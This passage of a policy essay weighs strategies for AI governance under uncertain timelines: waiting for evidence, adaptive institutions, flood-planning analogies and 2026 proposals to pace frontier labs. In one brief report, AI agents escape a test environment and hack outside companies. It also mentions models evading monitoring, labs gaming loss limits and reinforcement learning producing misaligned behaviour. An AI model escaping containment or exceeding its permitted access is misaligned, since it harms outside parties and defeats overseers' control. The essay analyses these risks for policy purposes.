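A ten-year ban on rules is itself a long commitment. Someone who waits for evidence keeps the ability to act on it, but under the ban, a state that found clear evidence of danger in 2028 could not have acted on it until 2035. In the worked example, waiting would then be worth 0 to that state instead of 45.

Congress could still have repealed the ban or passed a federal law. Winter and Bullock doubt that it would have done either soon, given how few bills it passes. They agree that federal rules should eventually replace some state ones, but they would decide on the federal approach first and then override only the state laws that conflict with it. They say the US has always followed that order with new technologies.

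The length of a ban matters a great deal. A ten-year ban that began in July 2025 would have run until mid-2035, more than two years past January 2033, the date by which Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gave a 63% chance of arrival. A three-year ban starting in June 2026 would have ended in mid-2029, a few months after the date by which he gave a 28% chance. The shorter ban is much closer to waiting for evidence, especially if Congress uses the three years to write something better.

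### Whether the evidence will come in time

In Forethought's essay, Ord argues that waiting for the uncertainty to clear is a mistake, because it very probably won't clear until events are upon us and only knee-jerk responses are left. He concludes that deciding to wait means choosing one of the bluntest options available. Bernanke's theory supports this reasoning, since investors have no reason to delay when uncertainty is unlikely to shrink soon.

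Winter and Bullock add that evidence is not enough without people who can use it. Governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers. They propose a strategy of "radical optionality", in which governments build that capacity now while avoiding overregulation.

Advocates of waiting can reply that they need to know which dangers are real, not when transformative AI will arrive, and that they can learn this gradually. In Pindyck's model the future never becomes certain, but waiting has value because information keeps coming in. Advocates of waiting can also accept Winter and Bullock's point about capacity, since hiring experts commits a government to far less than a licensing law would.

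Amodei's record gives some support to both sides. In 2023 and 2024, he thought the risks were too unclear for detailed legislation. Anthropic therefore backed laws in 2025 that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results, so that legislators could later use this evidence to write better-targeted rules. By June 2026, he thought the evidence had come, largely because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models posed real cybersecurity risks. He now wants compulsory outside testing for four kinds of danger, and wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. He would still hold off on harsher measures, which he thinks may be needed if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

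This is roughly how waiting should work, because the evidence came before transformative AI did and pointed to a particular danger. But Amodei also worries that governments' early actions are at least a year behind AI's progress, and Congress can take several years to pass a law. Supporters of waiting could shorten this delay by having legislators draft and debate testing rules in advance, so that only a vote remains when the evidence arrives. With 1,000 at stake, waiting is the better choice only if this brings the chance of acting too late below 12%, or below 65% if a rule written today has an even chance of missing the real danger.

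## The case for institutions built to change course

People who want to act early and people who want to wait both need government staff who can test a model, understand the results and write sensible rules. A third camp would build that ability first. Its supporters don't claim to know when transformative AI will arrive, so they look for measures that would help under most possible timelines.

### Radical optionality

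Winter and Bullock rest their strategy on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what its benefits and risks will be, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology with so many military uses will need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

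The second assumption is a reason to avoid strict rules now, and the third is a reason to have some rules. The case for starting today depends on the fourth, which is about lead time. If an agency could hire fifty good engineers in a month, it could safely wait to hire them.

"Radical" refers to how much governments should be prepared to commit. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, quotes the essay's call for "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital". Winter and Bullock reason that a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing could still be well worth taking when so much is at stake. This is a good reason not to worry about a testing agency's budget. It is less helpful for choosing between two measures, because it would justify almost anything cheap and political capital is scarcer than money. For example, a senator who spends a year on one AI bill has less time for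 another.

Winter and Bullock would start with rules that make companies disclose information. Transparency rules require companies to publish it, while reporting rules require them to give it to an agency in confidence, which suits sensitive matters such as how a lab protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule for the most advanced systems. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Once transparency and reporting rules exist, Winter and Bullock would add auditors to check whether a company's safety plan is good enough and whether the company follows it.

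Employees are another source of information. California's SB 53 protects lab staff who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if managing those risks is part of their job. The state's general whistleblower law protects people who report that someone has broken a law, but a lab can endanger the public without breaking one. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown security flaws in software. A company that released a similar model without warning would probably not have broken any law. A bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who report serious dangers of this kind.

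The essay also recommends that governments test models themselves, both for the results and to gain practice. It proposes giving the US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a legal footing and more money. CAISI's British counterpart gets about ten times as much as CAISI does. Agencies would hire more experts than they currently need and could call on a reserve of private-sector engineers in an emergency. They could also update legal definitions such as "frontier model" without a new statute. To protect labs from spies, the federal government would write voluntary security standards and could make them a condition of its grants and contracts.

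Winter and Bullock accept that most of this preparation would be unnecessary if AI progress stalled, and might not be enough if transformative AI were about to arrive. It is meant for timelines between those two, and to ensure that institutions already have staff when a crisis comes.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Planners who can't agree on a forecast can start with a plan instead and ask when it would fail. Robust Decision Making, a method from the US research institute RAND, does this with computer models. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a cycle of four steps:

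1. The people involved in the decision agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run the plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with its own set of assumptions.
3. They search the results for whatever the failures have in common.
4. They compare possible repairs and what each would cost, then put the repaired plan through the same process.

RAND used the method on a water plan for part of Southern California. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency had written the plan in 2005 without considering climate change. RAND tested it in 200 futures and counted a failure whenever the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 of them. High costs occurred only when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by 10% or more, the amount soaking into the ground fell by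 3% or more, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

RAND then tried a version with the same first steps plus a check every five years. The agency would act if the gap between projected supply and demand had grown past a preset limit. Failures dropped to about 30. The agency eventually chose an adaptive plan with extra early spending on recycling and on storing water for dry years. That plan had 25 failures.

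Most of the improvement came from the rule for revising the plan, which is encouraging for anyone planning around AI. But these figures are counts of futures, not probabilities, and they come from RAND's account of its own method. The agency also had a usable model of its water system. Nobody has an equally good model of how AI will develop, so a similar analysis for AI would depend much more on which futures the analysts thought to include.

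The method can still expose a hidden assumption. In 2007, Congress was debating whether to renew federal backing for terrorism insurance. Officials estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a huge attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that renewal saved money at almost any other level of compensation. A plan for AI might contain a similar mistake, such as assuming that governments would stay calm after a serious accident.

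### The Thames flood plan

Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, a related method, adds a plan for later measures. Planners estimate the conditions under which each measure would stop working and work out which measures could replace it. They commit to the first steps, then choose signs to monitor and triggers for changing course. Auckland Council, which uses the method to plan for rising seas, sets a trigger such as an agreed frequency of flooding. The trigger has to come early enough to leave time to switch before serious damage starts.

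London's flood defences are the best-known example. They include the Thames Barrier, eight other major barriers and more than 330 km of walls and embankments. The first Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, set out several ways to manage flood risk until the end of the century and a procedure for switching between them as climate projections change, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021).

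Under the current schedule in the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, planners prepare upgrades until 2035 and carry them out from 2035 to 2050. By 2040 they must decide what to do about the Thames Barrier, and the option they choose must be working by 2070. *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options, including improving the present barrier, building a new one and letting flood water onto four areas of marsh.

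*Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that planners moved the deadline from 2050 to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. That gives them 30 years before 2070 instead of 20. They also found that the options had become closer in costs and benefits, so they kept all of them open and will reassess them by 2030. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Adaptation Pathway Project* adds that upgrades will take significantly longer than people once thought, and that some walls must be raised sooner.

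The planners had therefore misjudged both sea-level rise and their own lead times, and regular reviews caught the errors with decades to spare. AI planners would have far less time to adjust, because AI forecasts can shift within months, while the sea rises slowly enough for a ten-year review to be useful.

### A regret table for AI

An invented example shows how to combine the two methods. Suppose that in January 2027 a government is deciding how to guard against dangerous AI, which might arrive in 2028, 2033 or 2040. Its advisers can't agree on the odds. The government could pass a strict law written for current models, wait for clear evidence, or build capacity by hiring testers and collecting reports from labs. The table gives the harm each plan prevents, minus its cost, in arbitrary units.

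| Plan | AI arrives in 2028 | AI arrives in 2033 | AI arrives in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict law now | 90 − 10 = 80 | 50 − 30 = 20 | 20 − 60 = −40 |
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Build capacity | 45 − 5 = 40 | 80 − 10 = 70 | 90 − 25 = 65 |

The strict law works well in 2028, but it fits later models less and less while its costs grow. Waiting costs nothing, but it is useless if AI comes early. The capacity plan has only a half-trained team in 2028 but a good one afterwards.

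*Regret* is the gap between a plan's result and the best result any available plan could achieve if AI arrived on the same date. If AI arrives in 2028, the best plan scores 80, so waiting has a regret of 80 and building capacity has a regret of 40. Across all the dates, the largest regret is 120 for the strict law, 80 for waiting and 40 for building capacity. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret would build capacity.

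That answer depends on the numbers. If three times as much harm is at stake in 2028, the strict law scores 260 on that date and capacity scores 130. Capacity then has a worst regret of 130, and the strict law becomes the better choice. The rule also ignores probabilities. Someone who gave 2028 a 70% chance and split the rest evenly would expect 53 units from the strict law and about 48 from capacity.

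The capacity plan is weakest if dangerous AI arrives early. The legislature could address this by passing strict testing rules now but leaving them dormant until government testers find a model that can do most of an AI researcher's job. The agency could then bring the rules into force in three months, whereas drafting and passing them after the discovery might take two years. If the discovery came six months before dangerous AI, the warning time would exceed the lead time, and the rules would be in force before the dangerous AI arrived.

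Keeping the dormant rules current costs another five units on every date, but the plan prevents more harm. It scores 75 − 10 = 65 in 2028, 90 − 15 = 75 in 2033 and 95 − 30 = 65 in 2040. Because 75 is a new best score for 2033, the other plans' regrets for that date rise by five.

| Plan | Regret, 2028 | Regret, 2033 | Regret, 2040 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict law now | 0 | 55 | 120 | 120 |
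| Wait | 80 | 35 | 0 | 80 |
| Build capacity | 40 | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Build capacity, with a trigger | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The trigger also helps when the stakes are higher. If three times as much harm is at stake in 2028, the plan's worst regret is 45, compared with 120 for the strict law.

But if the testers' discovery comes only two months ahead, the rules arrive too late. The government has spent the extra five units for nothing, and its regret in 2028 is 45, slightly worse than it would have been without a trigger. The government could get more warning by choosing an earlier sign, such as a model that does a quarter of a researcher's job, but it would also get more false alarms. Letting the rules lapse after a few months unless the testers renewed them would reduce the damage from those false alarms.

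### How far governments have gone

The British government has done part of this work. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for departments to test their policies against. They differ in how capable AI is, who controls it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks from 2029, and countries neglect safety as they race. The scenarios have no probabilities attached and assume no British policy response, so a department can add its own policy and examine how it would perform.

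The office wrote its first set of scenarios in 2023 and published it in April 2025. It began with 32 combinations of extreme outcomes, removed the implausible ones and had experts vote on the remaining 13. That is a reasonable way to produce a readable document, but Lempert and colleagues warn that a small choice of scenarios can look arbitrary. The fastest of the new scenarios already looks a little slow, because Lifland and colleagues' November forecast leaves a substantial chance that AI will overtake top experts before 2028. A department that tests its plans only against the five scenarios as written will not learn how those plans would hold up if AI advanced that quickly.

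*The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank CFG, recommends pairing scenarios with specific, quantified projections. That would make it easier to notice when a scenario is out of date.

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) have proposed a similar strategy for the United States, though it isn't government policy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* aims to help the country avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever route AI takes, without trying to win the race or restrict the pace of progress. The US would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that nobody would gain much by attacking. A state that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to panic about when it happens. The strategy draws on developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the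 Cold War.

RAND has also run crisis exercises set just after AGI appears. In one, participants wanted to have rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before the crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*). In another, the players' advice depended on how long they thought they had, and those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured aggressive action that bypassed normal government procedures (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). Exercises can't show how real officials would behave, but bypassing procedures is the sort of improvisation that advance planning is supposed to prevent.

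### Resilience without short timelines

People who expect slow change can support many of the same measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, however fast labs invent them. They want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands because they think this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

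People with very different forecasts recommend measures such as transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, so a government can adopt them without settling the argument about timelines. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for resilience as part of a strategy for competing with other countries, which widens the coalition further.

The agreement doesn't extend to releasing model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor think open models can improve resilience by spreading defensive tools and preventing monopoly, though they accept that openness could make a superintelligence harder to control. Winter and Bullock want the most important weights kept safe from foreign governments. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a state can't later decide to secure them.

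Resilience can also take a long time to build. Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* borrows a comparison from the scientist Michael Nielsen, that people became safer from fire mainly through building codes, detectors, insurance and professional fire brigades, and much less through safer matches. The comparison works well if AI changes the world over decades, but if AI arrives in 2028, most of the equivalent protections won't exist yet.

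### Would governments use the capacity?

The most obvious weakness is political. Watney, who leads public policy at Coefficient Giving, estimates that a CAISI able to carry out the Trump administration's own AI plan would cost about $84 million a year. Almost nobody objects, but inertia and low public interest have kept it from happening. Winter and Bullock report that Congress treated a bill to set up federal testing as a political gesture with no serious chance of passing. If governments won't fund something this cheap, they seem unlikely to use it firmly.

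Watney replies that policy changes in bursts. Within a year of the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the United States had created NASA, the defence research agency DARPA and a major education programme. Legislators then use whatever proposals are ready, so someone should prepare good ones in advance. This works for draft laws, which are cheap to write and can be kept until needed, but less well for a trained testing team, which needs years of funding before the burst comes. A dormant law helps here because legislators need the will to act only once, when the danger is still hypothetical and the companies have less reason to fight.

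### Convenient for industry, dangerous in the wrong hands

Taxpayers would pay for most of radical optionality and AI companies would have to do little, so it isn't surprising that some companies like it. Clark of Anthropic agrees with every recommendation, but doubted in 2025 that a similar list would be enough if powerful AI came soon. Bullock (2026) argues that companies gain from a capable government because a sudden public demand for regulation would otherwise produce clumsy rules. A policy isn't bad just because companies benefit from it, but they could support the reporting and testing while opposing every rule that the results might justify. Agreeing in advance on which results would trigger rules would show whether companies would accept the rules as well as the testing.

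Winter and Bullock deliberately left out any expansion of emergency powers, because a government could use them against its critics. They cite the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think officials used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against a domestic company over a contract negotiation. They argue that testing, hiring and whistleblower protection give a government little new power to coerce anyone, and they suggest requiring it to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Clark is less reassured, because a determined government can stretch a power well beyond what its drafters intended.

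The trigger makes this problem harder because an administration might misuse dormant rules that can stop a model's release within three months, and faster action leaves less time for public comment or a court challenge. A narrow law would be safer. It could name the test, limit what the agency may order, and let the order expire unless the legislature renews it. Each safeguard reduces speed or flexibility, and a government that expects very little warning will be tempted to drop them.

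### Flexible plans and weak promises

A lab or government can also use flexibility as an excuse, relaxing a commitment as soon as it becomes burdensome and calling the change adaptation. Making a plan adaptive does not by itself prevent this.

The two water plans suggest features that an AI lab could adopt. Before anyone knew whether a gap would appear, the California agency's plan set the size of gap that would force the agency to act. The Thames planners have published dates for their reviews and decisions, and when they learned that they had too little time, they moved the decision to an earlier date. An AI lab could publish the test result that would oblige it to act, the date of its next review and the name of an outside body that does the measuring. It could also make a safeguard easier to tighten than to loosen, for instance by letting managers tighten it at once but requiring notice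 and an outside opinion before they loosen it. A commitment with none of these features leaves the lab free to decide later whether to act.

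## The case for setting the pace by agreement

In the invented example, a government needed three months to bring dormant testing rules into force, and the plan failed because it had only two months' warning. The government could learn to act faster, or it could make AI developers wait. People in the fourth camp think labs and governments partly choose when advanced AI arrives. They want rivals to agree on a pace that leaves enough time for safety work and lawmaking.

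*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when developers in one country, or everywhere, pass a specified level of capability. An agreement could set a waiting period, such as a minimum number of days before a lab may use a new model, or a condition, such as no stronger model until monitoring has improved. Planners can schedule work around a waiting period. A condition gives them no date, but if developers keep to it, the safety work comes first, however long it takes.

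In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A legislature that could rely on that date would have time to pass a law, see how it worked and amend it.

### From a letter to a waiting period

On July 28, 2026, employees of the frontier labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow down automated AI development. The letter had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026). They wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary, but weren't asking for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

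A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to pause model training. Altman later said that developers might have to slow down so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities. The tools for a slowdown take time to build, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* argues for starting on them early because, without groundwork, companies and governments would either fail to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means.

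Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a more specific proposal in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants a speed limit to prevent successive AIs from each building the next with no human involved or understanding what is happening. A lab that trained a significantly stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. He would combine this with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators with roughly the same access as a lab's employees.

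This wait delays the use of each model but doesn't set a minimum interval between models. Under a 60-day rule, a lab that finished a better model every month could still do so, but its researchers would always be working with one at least two months old. Testers would be guaranteed 60 days with each model before the lab used it to help build another. That is too short for the three-month dormant rules in the example, though 90 days would be just enough. Neither wait is nearly long enough to draft and pass a new law. The lab might also reach the dangerous level during the wait by using its older models.

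*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how an auditor could check that a lab waits before deploying a new model internally. The lab would send the auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and the wait would begin when the auditor received it. During the wait, the lab could continue training from that version but otherwise use it only for safety testing. The required wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, and the auditor could allow early use in an emergency.

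*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel would start the clock only when the lab releases the model to the public. Patel reasons that using a model to build its successor is riskier than selling access to it, so a lab that can't safely sell access to a model shouldn't use it to build the next one. This version would also help outside planners, who would see each model at least 60 days before it could speed up research. But it would push labs to release models they might otherwise have withheld because of the risk of misuse.

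### Perplexity as a speed limit

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The suggested measure came from Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's scores on it eight days earlier.

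The metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of its training. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on each token is the negative natural log of the probability it gave the correct one, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss over many tokens. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

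OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of roughly 2.7), and models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of roughly 2.1).

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. He expects more transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Labs would not cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's tools that read a model's written reasoning.

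This approach lets people plan without forecasting when a dangerous capability will appear, because labs stop at an agreed score and stay there until the safety work is done. But somebody still has to choose the score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A limit could therefore be far too strict or far too loose.

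### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three reasons why loss alone makes a poor limit.

The most serious problem with a limit on loss is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a lab rewards a model for good answers and successful work. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reported Kaplan's figures in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

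OpenAI's curve supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz notes that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would have reflected hardly any of the progress in those years.

Kaplan also thinks labs could easily make their loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a lab that trains a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to any Z in the test, so its perplexity would be infinite. Any auditor would notice that, but catching subtler tricks would require experts to read the lab's training code and data. Sometimes it might be unclear whether a change was a trick.

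Kaplan still worries that a cap on pretraining would make labs do more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan cites evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Comparing labs is harder still, since each one measures loss on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another splits it into 130 with an average loss of 0.75. The second has a lower loss per token but a higher total loss (97.5 against 90), so it predicts the passage less well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A naive limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic, Kaplan's company,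 sooner, which gives it an interest in the argument. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix the comparison fairly easily with a shared test set.

These problems don't rule out Pachocki's idea, since he acknowledged several of them himself and never proposed using perplexity alone. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. More measures would make the limit harder to game but also harder to agree on. Larsen and colleagues would accept even the simple version, as long as a reasonable third party judged compliance.

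### How much time the labs have bought

Anthropic has already postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

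Forecasters have estimated how much these measures, and some larger ones, would postpone advanced AI.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
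| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

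The first figure comes from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and rests on the AI Futures Project's computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters use the model to estimate how much later a milestone arrives when a lab adopts a measure, and report the median of a wide range of results. For Anthropic's delay, they assumed that one pretraining run starts six weeks late while all other research continues. The figure is small because researchers can keep finding better methods during those weeks, and the late run can use them. The milestone therefore arrives later by only about 5–7% of the 42 days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

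The delay could still be useful. Anthropic wanted six more weeks to work on security before there were new weights to steal, and it may get them even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The estimate doesn't measure how much safer the company will be by January.

A waiting period for every model has a larger effect because it slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the delay is still shorter than people might expect because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. Their figures roughly agree with Lifland's, but both rely on the same AI Futures Project model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

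Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might buy "an extra year or two", but his waiting period falls well short of that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, scathingly compares the 14-day version to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. Even if six more generations of Claude each had to wait 14 days in turn, the total would be only 84 days.

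A 60-day wait would do little for slow projects. Under Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, a project due in January 2033 keeps 37% of its value. If the chance of arrival during the 2029–2032 term is spread evenly, moving every arrival date back by two months would raise that to about 38%, and moving it back by a year to about 46%. The stronger argument for the wait is that it gives testers time with each model.

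*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a way to get the full year. Labs would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. From January 2027, no more than 15% of a lab's computing power could go to research on making AI more capable. The rest could serve customers or support safety research, so the lab could keep earning money from its chips. Larsen and Dean still think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

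### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had supported the ban on state AI laws, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The accusation that Anthropic is seeking rules that would serve its own interests has some merit, because a company worth hundreds of billions can pay for audits and evaluators more easily than a newcomer can. Willison also notes that Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs. Such a crackdown would protect Anthropic's lead as well as its safeguards.

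Other parts of the plan would be strange choices for a company trying to capture its regulator. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with every rule. The waiting period would mostly hold back the leading labs and give those behind them time to catch up. Sacks's charge is more convincing against expensive testing requirements that apply to small developers, so a law could reduce the problem by exempting models well below the frontier.

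It would be a bigger concern if the labs policed themselves. The Rupture Brief reports that Altman and Brockman named no outside verifier or government overseer for their limits, and Larsen and colleagues found none in Pachocki's proposal either. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would spend its six-week delay on later stages of their training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Evaluators inside the company could check more reliably, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

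### Rivals outside the agreement

An agreement among US labs doesn't bind Chinese ones, and Amodei estimates that the US lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By Lifland's figures, a 60–90-day wait would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If China didn't slow down at all, that would use up roughly 30% to 80% of the lead, and a slowdown of one or two years would use up all of it.

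China would probably slow down somewhat. Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. Amodei also favors tightening export controls on chips while seeking cooperation with China on safety. These effects might make a delay of several months tolerable, but nobody has shown that they could make up for a delay of several years.

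Lifland thinks safety requires several years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei seems to think domestic rules and good engineering can make the risks very small. The two disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely, and neither can point to evidence that settles the question.

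### Progress that moves elsewhere

A slowdown can also shift a lab's progress from one training method to another. If an agreement limits pretraining, researchers can turn to reinforcement learning, as Kaplan fears. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter AI despite the cap.

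Researchers can also keep discovering better algorithms that the agreement doesn't yet let them use. This unused progress is called an overhang. If a rival steals it, or the limit ends, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without the agreement. Planners might then face a quiet year followed by an unusually fast one, with less warning than if nobody had slowed down.

Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and that the overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained. That depends on what people do with the time. A lab that has secured its model weights is better off even if progress then speeds up, but a legislature halfway through a bill may not be. Labs could soften the burst by lifting the limit in small steps. They could also restrict research on new algorithms as well as large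 training runs, but auditors would then need to see much more of their work.

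## Will warning come early enough to act on?

Adaptive planning and waiting for evidence both fail when a response takes longer to put in place than the warning allows, and AI has recently made several jumps in less time than many responses take.

### How quickly the tests fell

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. Epoch then declared the 14-month-old tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer measure progress.

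Progress in hacking was faster. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended network, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it within weeks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both Astra models compromised AISI's hardest network in every completed run, less than eight months after the first success on the small one.

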